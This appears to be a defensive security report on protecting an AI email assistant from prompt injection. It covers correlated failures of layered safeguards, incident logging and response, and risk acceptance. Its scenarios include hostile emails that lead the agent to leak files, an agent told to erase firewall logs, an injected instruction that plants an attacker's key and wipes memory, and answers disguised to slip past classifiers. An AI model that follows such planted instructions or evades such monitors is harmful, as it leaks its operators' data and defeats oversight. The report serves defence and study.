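The company would have to decide whether staff can overrule the reviewer. If they can't, the reviewer stops an average of 3.8 of the four dangerous actions a year but also blocks about 500 legitimate ones. If staff can overrule it and perform as well as volunteers with the best prompts, they restore about 430 of the legitimate actions but also approve an average of 0.9 dangerous ones a year. About one attack a year would then succeed, instead of one every five years. With the short description, about two a year would succeed. The company could let staff release a flagged reply to a known supplier,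 but require a phone call to the recipient before anyone releases a price list.

Input classifiers can also give early warning without blocking anything. People won't read 100,000 alarms one by one, but software can group similar ones. If 40 nearly identical emails trigger the classifier in an hour, someone may be preparing an attack, and the company can temporarily turn off the assistant's access to internal files.

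## Do several layers protect as well as their separate error rates suggest?

The estimate of one successful attack on the email assistant every five years came from multiplying two error rates. Four of the year's 100 attacks deceive the model, and the automated reviewer misses 5% of those, which leaves 0.2 successful attacks a year. The estimate is right only if attacks that deceive the model are no harder for the reviewer to catch than other attacks.

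Defence in depth means using several protections, each able to catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that its benefit depends on whether the protections fail independently. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail at the same time, the system still fails 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

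### The formula for two layers

Suppose two layers check the same attacks. The first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. Score each attack 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if not. The covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and r is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

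For the email assistant, p₁ is 4% and p₂ is 5%. Assume the reviewer's 5% is an average over the harmful actions that all 100 attacks call for, including those the model resists. The number of successful attacks then depends heavily on r:

| Correlation of misses | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.43 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 triples the number of successful attacks. The lower the layers' miss rates, the more multiplying them understates how many attacks get through. At that correlation, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks both miss 1.9%, about twice the 1% that multiplication predicts. Two layers that each miss 1% both miss about 0.11%, which is 11 times the predicted 0.01%.

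### Rules and reviewers on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer consisted of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four layers were model reviewers, three of them Claude models and the fourth GPT-5.5.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the Claude reviewers missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss 1.4%. They jointly missed seven of the 560, or 1.3%. Two Claude reviewers that each missed 10.5% should have jointly missed 1.1%, but they missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. Solving the formula for r gives

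r = (0.0518 − 0.105²) / (0.105 × 0.895) ≈ 0.43.

Each of those two reviewers missed 10.5% of the actions overall (59), but 49% of the actions that the other missed (29 of 59). The rules missed 12% of the actions that the reviewer paired with them missed (seven of 59), which is close to the rules' overall miss rate.

Yang expresses the result as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent layers, each with the pair's average miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate that was observed:

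n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two reviewers, n is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second reviewer was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and one reviewer, n is about 2.1. The measure says nothing about how good the layers are, since two layers that each miss 90% of attacks independently also score 2.

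Using reviewers from different companies hardly helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other four reviewers, the pairs were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. At the average correlation Kohli measured, 0.39, adding more models would never bring the total above 2.6 independent votes. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a panel that votes works differently from a stack in which any layer can block, but both suggest that models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes.

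There are reasons to be cautious about the good result for the rules. With only seven joint misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. Yang also developed the rules, tuned them on some of the test actions, and added new rules when other test actions exposed gaps. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud access and databases. On another team's collection of 558 risky commands, the overlap in misses for pairs of rules and reviewer was only about midway between complete overlap and the level expected under independence.

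The study also did not test an attacker who adapts. The 1.3% is an average over a fixed set of actions, not a worst-case rate, because an attacker who discovered one of the seven actions that got past both layers could use it every time.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attackers, though against jailbreak defences on chatbots. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

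1. How often the same harmful request can get past each layer when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one.
2. How often two layers miss the same prompt. The formula applies to this quantity.
3. How often an attacker gets past the assembled system.

Suppose one email gets the price list past the assistant's filter and a different email gets it past the reviewer. Both layers are vulnerable to the same theft, but perhaps no single email beats both. The layers' separate error rates don't show whether one does. Even testing the same emails on each layer alone wouldn't show how often they beat the full system, because some layers alter the input or the model's behaviour before later layers run.

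Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven layers. The first five were a filter for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, a test for odd tokens, two probes that read the target model's internal activity, and a separate guard model that classified prompts and answers. The last two were a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a wrapper that ran several slightly altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

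Without any defence, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3% and the wrapper alone to 65%, while the other five layers made no detectable difference. All seven layers together reduced it to 2.3%, which is not detectably better than the guard model alone.

To see how the weaker layers combined, the researchers removed the guard model and tested the other six. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% of requests on its own, and all six together let through 57.3%, an improvement of 7.4 percentage points. The separate tests had suggested an improvement of 17.4 points, because only 47.3% of requests got past every layer when the attacker faced them one at a time. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

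The 47.3% is the overlap of six separate tests, so it already accounts for some requests being easier than others. Multiplying the six success rates would give about 14%. That would be a poor estimate even if the layers were independent, because each rate includes the target model's own refusals and multiplying counts them six times.

The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, small open models from 2023, so the percentages above, which are for Vicuna, are weak evidence about a current product. On Llama-2, the same six layers let through 6.3%, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate tests, so the prediction was again too low. The results also depended on the attacker. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first.

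### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two layers can miss the same attacks because some attacks are harder than others, even if the layers share no mechanism. Suppose both of Yang's reviewers always catch the same 79% of dangerous actions, and each has an independent 50% chance of missing any given action in the other 21%. Each would miss 10.5% of all dangerous actions. Both would miss a quarter of the hard cases, or 5.25% of all dangerous actions, which is almost exactly what Yang found.

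A shared blind spot could produce the same numbers. Suppose both reviewers always miss a particular 4.9% of actions and independently miss 5.9% of the rest. Each again misses 10.5% of all actions, and they jointly miss 5.2%. If the company added a third reviewer of the same kind, the joint miss rate would fall to 2.6% if the problem was hard cases, but only to about 4.9% if it was a blind spot.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that independently written programs tend to fail together if some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

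Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness disables several protections. In the email assistant, the cause could be a supplier's update that makes both the main model and the reviewer easier to deceive, or a stolen administrator account that can switch off every filter. Ghanem warns that using separate teams or suppliers is weak evidence that layers will fail independently, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

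Estimates of how much request difficulty explains the association between safeguards' failures vary widely. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the undefended Vicuna model, and successes in the two runs had a correlation of about 0.62, even though there were no safeguards that could share a weakness. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without defences removed 71% of the association between safeguards on Vicuna, excluding pairs with the guard model, but only 34% on Llama-2.

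Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the reviewers' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending partly on which other layers are used to judge what is hard. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty in the main test, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model.

Neither stack study can therefore show how much of the correlation comes from shared mechanisms. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes manual inspection of the faults because overlap alone doesn't show whether failures have the same root cause.

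The actions that were hard for the reviewers were not especially hard for Yang's rules, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the kind of layer. If so, a layer that works differently from the others has a good chance of catching what they miss, whichever explanation is right.

### The cost in refusals and broken tasks

Every layer that can block an attack can also block legitimate work. If two filters independently block fractions f₁ and f₂ of harmless messages, together they block a fraction 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) of them.

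Suppose the company adds a second input filter and blocks any message that either filter flags. Each filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The first filter alone lets five attacks a year reach the model and blocks about 100,000 legitimate messages. If the two filters' errors were independent, adding the second would cut the attacks that reach the model to 0.25 a year but raise the number of legitimate messages blocked to about 199,000.

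If the two filters' misses and false alarms were each correlated at 0.43, 2.3 attacks would get through and the company would lose about 156,000 legitimate messages. When the filters' errors overlap, the second filter stops fewer additional attacks but also blocks fewer additional legitimate messages. The company would still lose about 21,000 more legitimate messages for each additional attack stopped, and the model would have resisted most of those attacks anyway.

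Layers can also interact to cause refusals that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna on 100 harmless requests, which were counterparts of the harmful ones rather than ordinary traffic. The undefended model refused 8. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 different requests between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. The researchers think these extra refusals occurred because the refusal prompt and the wrapper both change how the model answers.

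An agent can fail in more ways than a chatbot because it has to pass exact values to its tools. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 13 prompt-injection defences, alone and in combination, on the AgentDojo benchmark, using an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares no defence with two of the stacks:

| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Attacks written for the stack that succeeded |
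|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 13.3% | n/a |
| Markers around outside text, and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Markers, two text cleaners and an action checker | 5% | 0% | 8% |

The four-layer stack's perfect result against fixed attacks is weak evidence of security, because the stack completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks and an agent that does so little will rarely do harm. When the researchers wrote attacks for each complete stack, the four-layer stack did no better than the two-layer stack.

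The researchers traced 30 of the four-layer stack's 38 failures to interactions between layers. A simpler pair of defences shows how this happens. In one task the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. The first defence added a marker after each word. The second removed text that looked like a command, but ignored anything shorter than eight characters. It would have ignored "Help me", which has seven, but the markers made the title longer. It therefore deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Running the two defences in the opposite order fixed the problem.

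Such faults can often be repaired. When the researchers recorded where each piece of cleaned text had come from, the four-layer stack completed 35% of ordinary tasks instead of 5%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. However, the two-layer stack completed more than twice as many tasks.

### Choosing layers by what they add

A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much protection it will add to the other layers. In Yang's study, the three Claude reviewers together failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, counting a referral to a person as a failure. The table shows how many of those 32 each possible fourth layer would have stopped.

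| Layer added | Misses when used alone | Stopped out of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| The rules plus extra ones for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 as a fourth reviewer | 9.8% | 13 |
| A list of 50 banned patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 had the best score alone, but it stopped fewer than half as many of the remaining actions as the rules did. The extra cloud rules improved the rule layer's score but added nothing to the stack, because the reviewers already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. The list of banned patterns performed very poorly by itself, but it stopped two actions that all three reviewers had let through. The rules were tuned on some of these actions, which probably inflated their results, so a company should make the same comparison on its own data.

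The way a test counts referrals can change which layer looks best. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the dangerous actions to a person. If every referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 on its own misses only 1.4% of the dangerous actions. That figure would overstate how well it protects the email assistant if the assistant's staff approved dangerous actions as often as the volunteers in the approval studies did.

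Layers are more likely to make different mistakes when they use different information. A persuasive email could deceive both the assistant's model and a reviewer that reads it. A reviewer that never receives the email is less likely to be deceived, and a check of the recipient's address doesn't depend on the email's wording.

One layer with more information can sometimes replace two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic defence against jailbreaks in which one classifier read the user's request and another read only the model's answer. Attackers got round it by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that read the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for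 the older pair. Two weaknesses are too few to confirm the improvement, and the new classifier cost about 50% more to run. Tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks also suggested that a probe of the model's internal activity picks up signals that a separate classifier misses, so the two work better together.

A layer that uses different information from the others helps only if it can recognise the attack. Only the model and the reviewer can stop a reply that accepts Harlow's 10% price rise because of a deception, however many recipient checks and data labels the company adds. Counting the layers that could stop each kind of attack is therefore more useful than counting all the layers in the system.

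A layer whose errors correlate with another's can still be worth having. The second of Yang's two Claude reviewers cut missed actions from 10.5% to 5.2%, which is worthwhile if it costs little to run and raises few false alarms. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found a similar benefit when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. The programs often failed on the same inputs, but taking the majority answer of three still cut the average number of failures in a million tests by two-thirds, from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, fewer than one failure would have remained.

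To measure how correlated its own layers' errors are, the company can run its test attacks with every layer recording a verdict but none blocking. Otherwise, once one layer blocks an attack, the testers can't see what the later layers would have done. The log should include the model version for every verdict, because the version that answers may not be the one requested. Yang requested Opus 5 as one of the reviewers, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches, usually with no sign of the change except the recorded version. The testers can then switch blocking on, attack the whole application, and count how many ordinary tasks it still completes.

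Measuring the combined error rate directly takes many tests, which is partly why multiplying the separate rates is tempting. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% of attacks get past both the model and the reviewer, the company would need to run about 1,500 independent test attacks with none succeeding.

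## How are attacks detected and contained after launch?

Even if only one attack in five years gets past all the email assistant's protections, the company has to notice it, or the attacker can repeat it. Good records also let the company work out what happened, repair what it can and find other victims.

### The case for expecting compromise

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) argue that companies should treat security failures in AI applications as a normal part of operation. No sizeable program is free of defects, red-teaming and training leave gaps, and a filter usually examines only one input or action at a time. They therefore call for continuous monitoring of the whole application, much as security teams already monitor laptops and servers.

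The paper divides an application's work into eight stages:

1. The user submits a request.
2. The application asks a tool service which tools are available.
3. The application sends the request and the tool descriptions to the model, which may also draw on document search or stored memory.
4. The model proposes tool calls.
5. The application runs them and collects the results.
6. The application assembles the model's final input.
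7. The model writes the final answer.
8. The application delivers the answer to the user.

An agent may go through stages 3 to 5 many times. For each of 14 kinds of threat, the paper lists the stages where it can appear and the records that could reveal it. The table shows how three of these threats apply to the email assistant.

| Threat | Where it can appear | Useful records | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
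| Prompt injection | The user's request, retrieved text, tool results | The source of each text, a checksum to detect changes, the expected format of each tool result | A field for an order number contains a paragraph of instructions |
| Leak of sensitive data | Document search, the final answer, the logs themselves | Which user retrieved which file, and what a scan of the answer found | A junior employee's search returns the salary files |
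| Runaway loop | Between the model and its tools | Steps, tokens and tool calls per request | One request for a summary sets off 400 searches |

The 2026 incidents support the premise that some attacks and mistakes will get through. But this is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't measure how many attacks these records would reveal, how many false alarms they would raise or what they would cost. It also doesn't test its stronger claim that the lack of monitoring is a bigger barrier to trustworthy deployment than the limits of the models.

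Some of the proposed signals would work poorly for email. One is text that reads like an instruction where the application expected data, but business mail often contains requests like "please send the invoice". Other signals require access to the model's internal activity, which a company using a supplier's API usually doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They don't cover ordinary software flaws, so the company still needs conventional monitoring to catch threats such as a malicious send-mail package.

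### What the email assistant should log

Suppose the assistant has sent next year's price list to a stranger. To reconstruct how, investigators need the following records, linked by a session number:

- The source of every text in the model's input, including emails, files and stored memories. Each needs a permanent identification number, an author or sender, and an arrival time.
- The exact versions of the model, the system prompt and the settings.
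- The model's raw output.
- Every tool call and its arguments, such as the recipient and the attached file, including calls that failed.
- Every permission decision, with the account that the application used and the rule that allowed or blocked the call.
- Every approval, with the name of the person who gave it and what the screen showed.
- The result of each action, such as the mail server's confirmation that it accepted the message.

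The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) explains that the raw output matters because a model may respond differently to the same input. Investigators therefore can't count on recreating the original output by running the model again.

Identification numbers help only if the log also records what each one refers to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using 64 saved cases from a simulated banking agent. The agent cited its sources with short labels such as "in-3", and another model had to work out from the logs which record each label meant. In 28 cases, the researchers had withheld the table linking labels to records, which was needed to establish the answer. Claude Sonnet still named a source in 26 of these cases and was right in 22, but the evidence it had did not establish the answer. A company would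 need stronger evidence before accusing a supplier of sending an attack.

A log can also record an agent's steps in too little detail to find the cause of an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, a program that produced a research report containing false information. The log was detailed enough to rule out the web pages the program had read, which left its stored documents as the suspected source. But the log didn't show which function had loaded which file, so the analyst had 1,518 places in the code to check, which would take hours by hand. If the program had logged the details of each file just before loading it, the analyst could have identified and removed the poisoned one.

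Attackers may also try to erase the evidence. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

### Failed tool calls as an early warning

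An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. Suppose a company allows its assistant to send internal files only to approved addresses. A stranger's first email gets the assistant to attach the company's price list, and the rule blocks the message. The second email gets it to search for a price file under the wrong name, and the search fails. Nothing has leaked, but both attempts are in the log, and the company can block the sender before a third attempt.

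Failed calls also happen in ordinary work, because models get file names wrong and permissions expire, so a single failure is weak evidence of an attack. Two blocked messages to the same unfamiliar address, or several failures after emails from one sender, are much more suspicious.

This method has large gaps. If the model ignores the hostile text, it makes no tool call, so the attempt doesn't appear among the failed calls. An attacker who has practised on another copy of the assistant may succeed with the first email they send the company. The company should therefore log successful calls as carefully as failed ones.

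### Responding to a leaked price list

If an alert shows that the price list has gone to an unknown address, revoking access and notifying people are much the same as after any other break-in. The remaining steps differ more, because the attacker's instructions may still be in an inbox or the assistant's memory as ordinary text, and no software patch will reliably stop the model from following them again.

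1. **Stop the agent.** Code outside the model should turn off the assistant's tools and end any jobs it has started. Telling the assistant to stop is unreliable. Replacing the model doesn't end the incident either, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, because the cause may lie in a stored prompt, a memory or a plug-in.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the assistant's access to the mail server and the file store, and blocks its outgoing connections. It also has to look for access that the agent has given to others. In an example from Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, a hidden instruction gets a coding agent to register an attacker's login key and later clear its own memory. Someone who noticed only the missing memory and restored it would leave the attacker's key in place.
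3. **Preserve records.** Investigators copy the logs, prompts, memory and search index before anyone cleans them. In an ordinary incident, a quick restart of a faulty program might be harmless, but resetting an agent's memory can destroy the only copy of the attack. CoSAI recommends making copies before containment. If data is still leaking, it makes more sense to revoke access first, since that needn't erase anything.
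4. **Remove poisoned memory or documents.** The hostile email is still in the inbox, so the next request for a summary could start the attack again. The company has to quarantine the email and any copies in the search index, saved summaries and memory. If it can't tell which memories came from the email, it can restore a copy from before the email arrived.
5. **Reverse actions.** Staff can restore deleted files, cancel meetings and correct records that the assistant changed. They can't take back the price list. They can ask the recipient to delete it and warn the sales team that competitors may have it.
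6. **Find other affected sessions.** Investigators search the logs for the same email, sender and destination, and for every session that used a poisoned memory. The search should start from the day the hostile text arrived, which may be weeks before the leak. Replaying the email can't clear a session, because the model may resist it in the replay after obeying it the first time.
7. **Notify the people affected and the authorities.** CoSAI lists overlapping rules with strict deadlines, including the breach laws of all 50 US states and the EU's GDPR for personal data, and advises companies to consult a lawyer. A leak of salary files is much more likely to trigger these laws than a leak of prices. The model's supplier should also hear about the attack. CISA has published a playbook for government and industry to work together on AI security incidents.
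8. **Turn the event into a test.** The company adds the email, with the memory and permissions that existed at the time, to the attacks it reruns after every change. It then fixes the rule that let the file out and returns the assistant's powers gradually. The assistant could start with summaries, then regain file search, and regain the send-mail tool last.

CoSAI's framework adapts NIST's general advice on incident response and covers most of these steps. It also adjusts containment to the type of application, for example by resetting memory if the application has any, or by disabling an agent's tools. However, its sample playbook for prompt injection starts by scanning for known attack templates, so a new attack may never trigger it. The playbook ends with an alert and a log entry, and has no step for reversing the agent's actions. The company could add the missing steps and rehearse the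 plan, ideally with a test email that sets off the alert.

### How well detection and response work

Most of the available figures come from benchmarks, where researchers know that an attack took place. Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful injections with logs of normal work containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer works backwards through the log from a suspicious action, separating actions that fit the user's request from actions that don't. It identified the tool call that had brought in the hostile text 94.17% of the time.

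That is a good result, but somebody has to notice the suspicious action before AgentTracer can trace it. If the company notices half of all successful attacks and AgentTracer performs as well on its logs, the company will find the source of about 47% of all successful attacks. AgentTracer mainly examines the log since the user's latest request, so it might trace a leak to a poisoned memory but miss the email that planted the memory weeks earlier. It also assumes that nobody has altered the logs, and it needs a record of the model's reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming a weaker signal for monitoring.

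Cai and colleagues built a tool that analyses source code as well as logs, and it found the correct entry point in all eight incidents they studied. It works on applications with a fixed workflow, so it wouldn't cover the email assistant, whose model chooses the next step.

Language models can help with an investigation, but they seem better at finding problems than at fixing them. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to compromised computers, models tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. They averaged 58.8% on detecting the mechanisms that let an intruder stay in a system, but only 31.8% on planning, a score for the quality of the investigation and response. CoSAI adds that an attacker can target the AI tools used for forensics. A model that reads the hostile email during an investigation could be deceived by it too, so it should work in a sandbox where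 it cannot send or delete anything.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a faster, automatic response. After certain tool calls, the agent uses a written rule to check for a problem, such as whether it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Detection and repair rates were above 90%. The check took 7 to 12 seconds on average and the repair another 11 to 26, depending on the kind of agent.

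A company should expect weaker results than these. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, which a company wouldn't have for real attacks. The system raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the agent failed to complete 32 of them, so they were a limited test of normal work. The system also relies on the agent to judge its own actions. A separate monitor would be safer, because an attacker may have just deceived the agent.

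The repair rate also leaves out damage that nobody could repair. For the coding agent, repair was impossible in 18 of the 25 categories of risky behaviour, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, and there the system could only try to prevent a repeat.

### Acting before the damage spreads

People respond much more slowly than these automatic checks. If an agent acts every ten seconds and an employee takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent can take 60 actions in the meantime. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend controls that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

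An automatic response should be narrow, because most alarms are false. The action reviewer described earlier would raise about ten false alarms a week, and shutting down the whole assistant each time would make it nearly useless. An attacker could also shut it down by sending obvious attacks. Turning off file search and outgoing mail for the affected session would contain most attacks and let other employees keep working.

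The company can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. The mail server can hold every message with an internal file attached for ten minutes so that staff or software can cancel it. A limit of, say, five such messages an hour would cap the damage if nobody responded in time. Deleted files can go to a folder that the assistant can't empty. The hold and the limit delay some urgent mail, and the hold doesn't help if nobody notices the attack until the next day.

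### Private data and storage

A complete log of the email assistant contains the company's correspondence, so the log is itself a valuable target. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly but writes the customer's card number and security code to a log in plain text. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storage, and recording who reads the logs. However, masking may hide text that investigators need.

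One compromise is to encrypt the full text, let only a few investigators open it, and delete it sooner than the less sensitive records of tool calls and permissions. The company still has to choose a retention period long enough to investigate attacks that are discovered late. Anthropic's review of its test records found a break-in from months earlier, and a 30-day limit would have deleted the evidence.

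Storage is a smaller problem for this assistant. If each of the 10 million messages produced 100 kilobytes of records, the company would store one terabyte a year. Agents that work for hours produce far more records, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that many of these are repetitive and make useful signals hard to find. In the supplier request that opened this report, the same email goes into the model's input three times. The log can store the text once and then refer to it by number, which saves space and makes it easier to find every session that included the email.

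## How is the remaining risk estimated, accepted and reviewed?

Even with a good response plan, the email assistant will occasionally leak something or send something it shouldn't. Somebody at the company has to decide whether that is tolerable before launch, and again when the assistant or the attacks on it change.

### From a list of files to a signature

For the assistant, the procedure could go like this:

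1. Staff list what the assistant can reach and what it can do. It can reach price lists, salary files and years of correspondence. It can search files and send mail in the company's name.
2. They trace each path from a possible cause to a harm. One path runs from a stranger's email through the model and the file search to the send-mail tool. Others need no attacker, such as a draft that goes out too early.
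3. Beside each path they write the protections that could stop it and who maintains each one. The list for a false promise to Harlow would be short.
4. They estimate how often each path will still succeed, and what a success would cost.
5. The company chooses whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, transfer it or accept it.
6. A named person makes that choice and signs it.
7. The same person sets a date for the next review and lists the events that would bring it forward.

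Risk estimation should start early in a project, because a team that has spent a year building an assistant will find it much harder to conclude that nobody should use it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an organisation to document the security risks and planned protections while it is still deciding whether to create the system.

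For the stolen price list, reducing the risk could mean letting the assistant open only one customer's prices at a time. Avoiding it means removing the file search or the send-mail tool. Transferring it usually means buying insurance or signing a contract that makes a supplier pay. An insurer may cover lost income and legal fees, but the competitor still has the prices. Accepting it means changing nothing and being ready to bear the consequences.

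The person who accepts the risk should be someone whose budget suffers if the estimate is wrong, and who can order the assistant switched off. The sales director is probably the right person for prices, and the head of personnel for salary files. The engineers who built the assistant should supply the evidence, but they have an interest in seeing it launched. The company can also limit the expected losses a director can accept, for example to £100,000 a year, and send anything larger to the board.

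Acceptance of the remaining risk should expire on the review date unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a decision about last year's model and tools will still apply to this year's. If the acceptance expires, the application can go back to only preparing drafts.

### An estimate for the price list

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = attacks a year × share that succeed × damage per success.

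Earlier estimates for the assistant ranged from one successful attack every five years to four a year, depending mainly on how well the reviewer worked. We assume here that one attack a year succeeds, which is 1% of the 100 attacks, and that losing next year's full price list would cost £2 million.

| Change to the assistant | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
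| None | 1% | £2 million | £2 million |
| Better model or filters | 0.1% | £2 million | £200,000 |
| Limit on damage | 1% | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | £50,000 | £5,000 |

The limit on damage does better here partly because it cuts damage fortyfold, while the better model cuts attack success only tenfold. On this calculation, a limit that cut damage tenfold would do only as well as the better model.

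The two changes differ more when an attacker persists. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is under 10%, but the attacker can bring it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing. With the damage limit, extra attempts may cause more incidents, but each incident still costs no more than £50,000.

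Code can enforce a rule about files, such as one customer's prices per session, but not a limit in pounds, so somebody has to judge that one customer's prices are worth at most £50,000. The rule also has to apply across sessions, because a hostile email sent to 40 employees could collect 40 customers' prices in 40 sessions and bring the loss back to £2 million. The application could therefore let one price file a day go to a new address and hold any others until a person has checked them.

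### How far to trust the £2 million

The figure of 100 attacks is invented, and real attack rates are largely unmeasured. The 1% is not much more certain, because test results don't reliably apply to other attackers, as the retest of Opus 5 in coding showed. The £2 million is based on a guess about how competitors would use the prices.

If each of the three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anything from £2,000 to £2 billion. All three would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end, so the plausible range is narrower, but still too wide to budget by.

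Attackers also respond to what the company does. If a successful attack starts to pay £2 million, more people will try, so the number of attacks and the share that succeed may both rise with the value of the target. The formula treats them as fixed, so it can underestimate the loss. It also overestimates the loss in one respect, because it counts the full £2 million for every theft, although a second thief who takes the same price list does less extra harm than the first.

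Even if the average is correct, the loss in most years will differ from it. With 100 independent attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the company has a 37% chance of no successful attack and so no loss, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would cost at least £4 million.

Rare large losses make a company's own records much less reliable for estimating risk. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost £10,000 and the other costs £199 million. The average loss is about £2 million per successful attack. But with one successful attack a year, the company has a 90% chance of going ten years without a £199 million loss. It would then estimate its yearly loss at £10,000, which is 200 times too low. A single £199 million loss might bankrupt it.

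### Estimates, hard limits and assurance cases

Despite these problems, numerical estimates are useful. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces draft guidance on technology risk, recommends stating risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide money between them. Ratings such as "high" and "medium" are of little help to a director choosing between a better filter and a new fire alarm.

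A comparison often needs less precision than a forecast. A filter that costs £90,000 a year and cuts successful attacks by 90% removes 90% of the expected loss, so it pays for itself if the expected loss without it is more than £100,000 a year. The sales director may not know whether the true figure is £500,000 or £5 million, but can still be confident that it is above £100,000.

A worst-case limit doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. David C defines the possible impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. The company can work that out from a list of tools and permissions, without knowing how many attackers there are or how persuasive they will be. With the £50,000 limit, losses would total at most £5 million even if all 100 attacks in a year succeeded. Hard limits are therefore the best protection against losses on the scale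 of £199 million, which don't show up in an average.

Nearly every useful tool has a severe worst case, so a company that looked only at worst cases would not even give its staff email. Limits can also have gaps, such as the approved Teams service that EchoLeak exploited.

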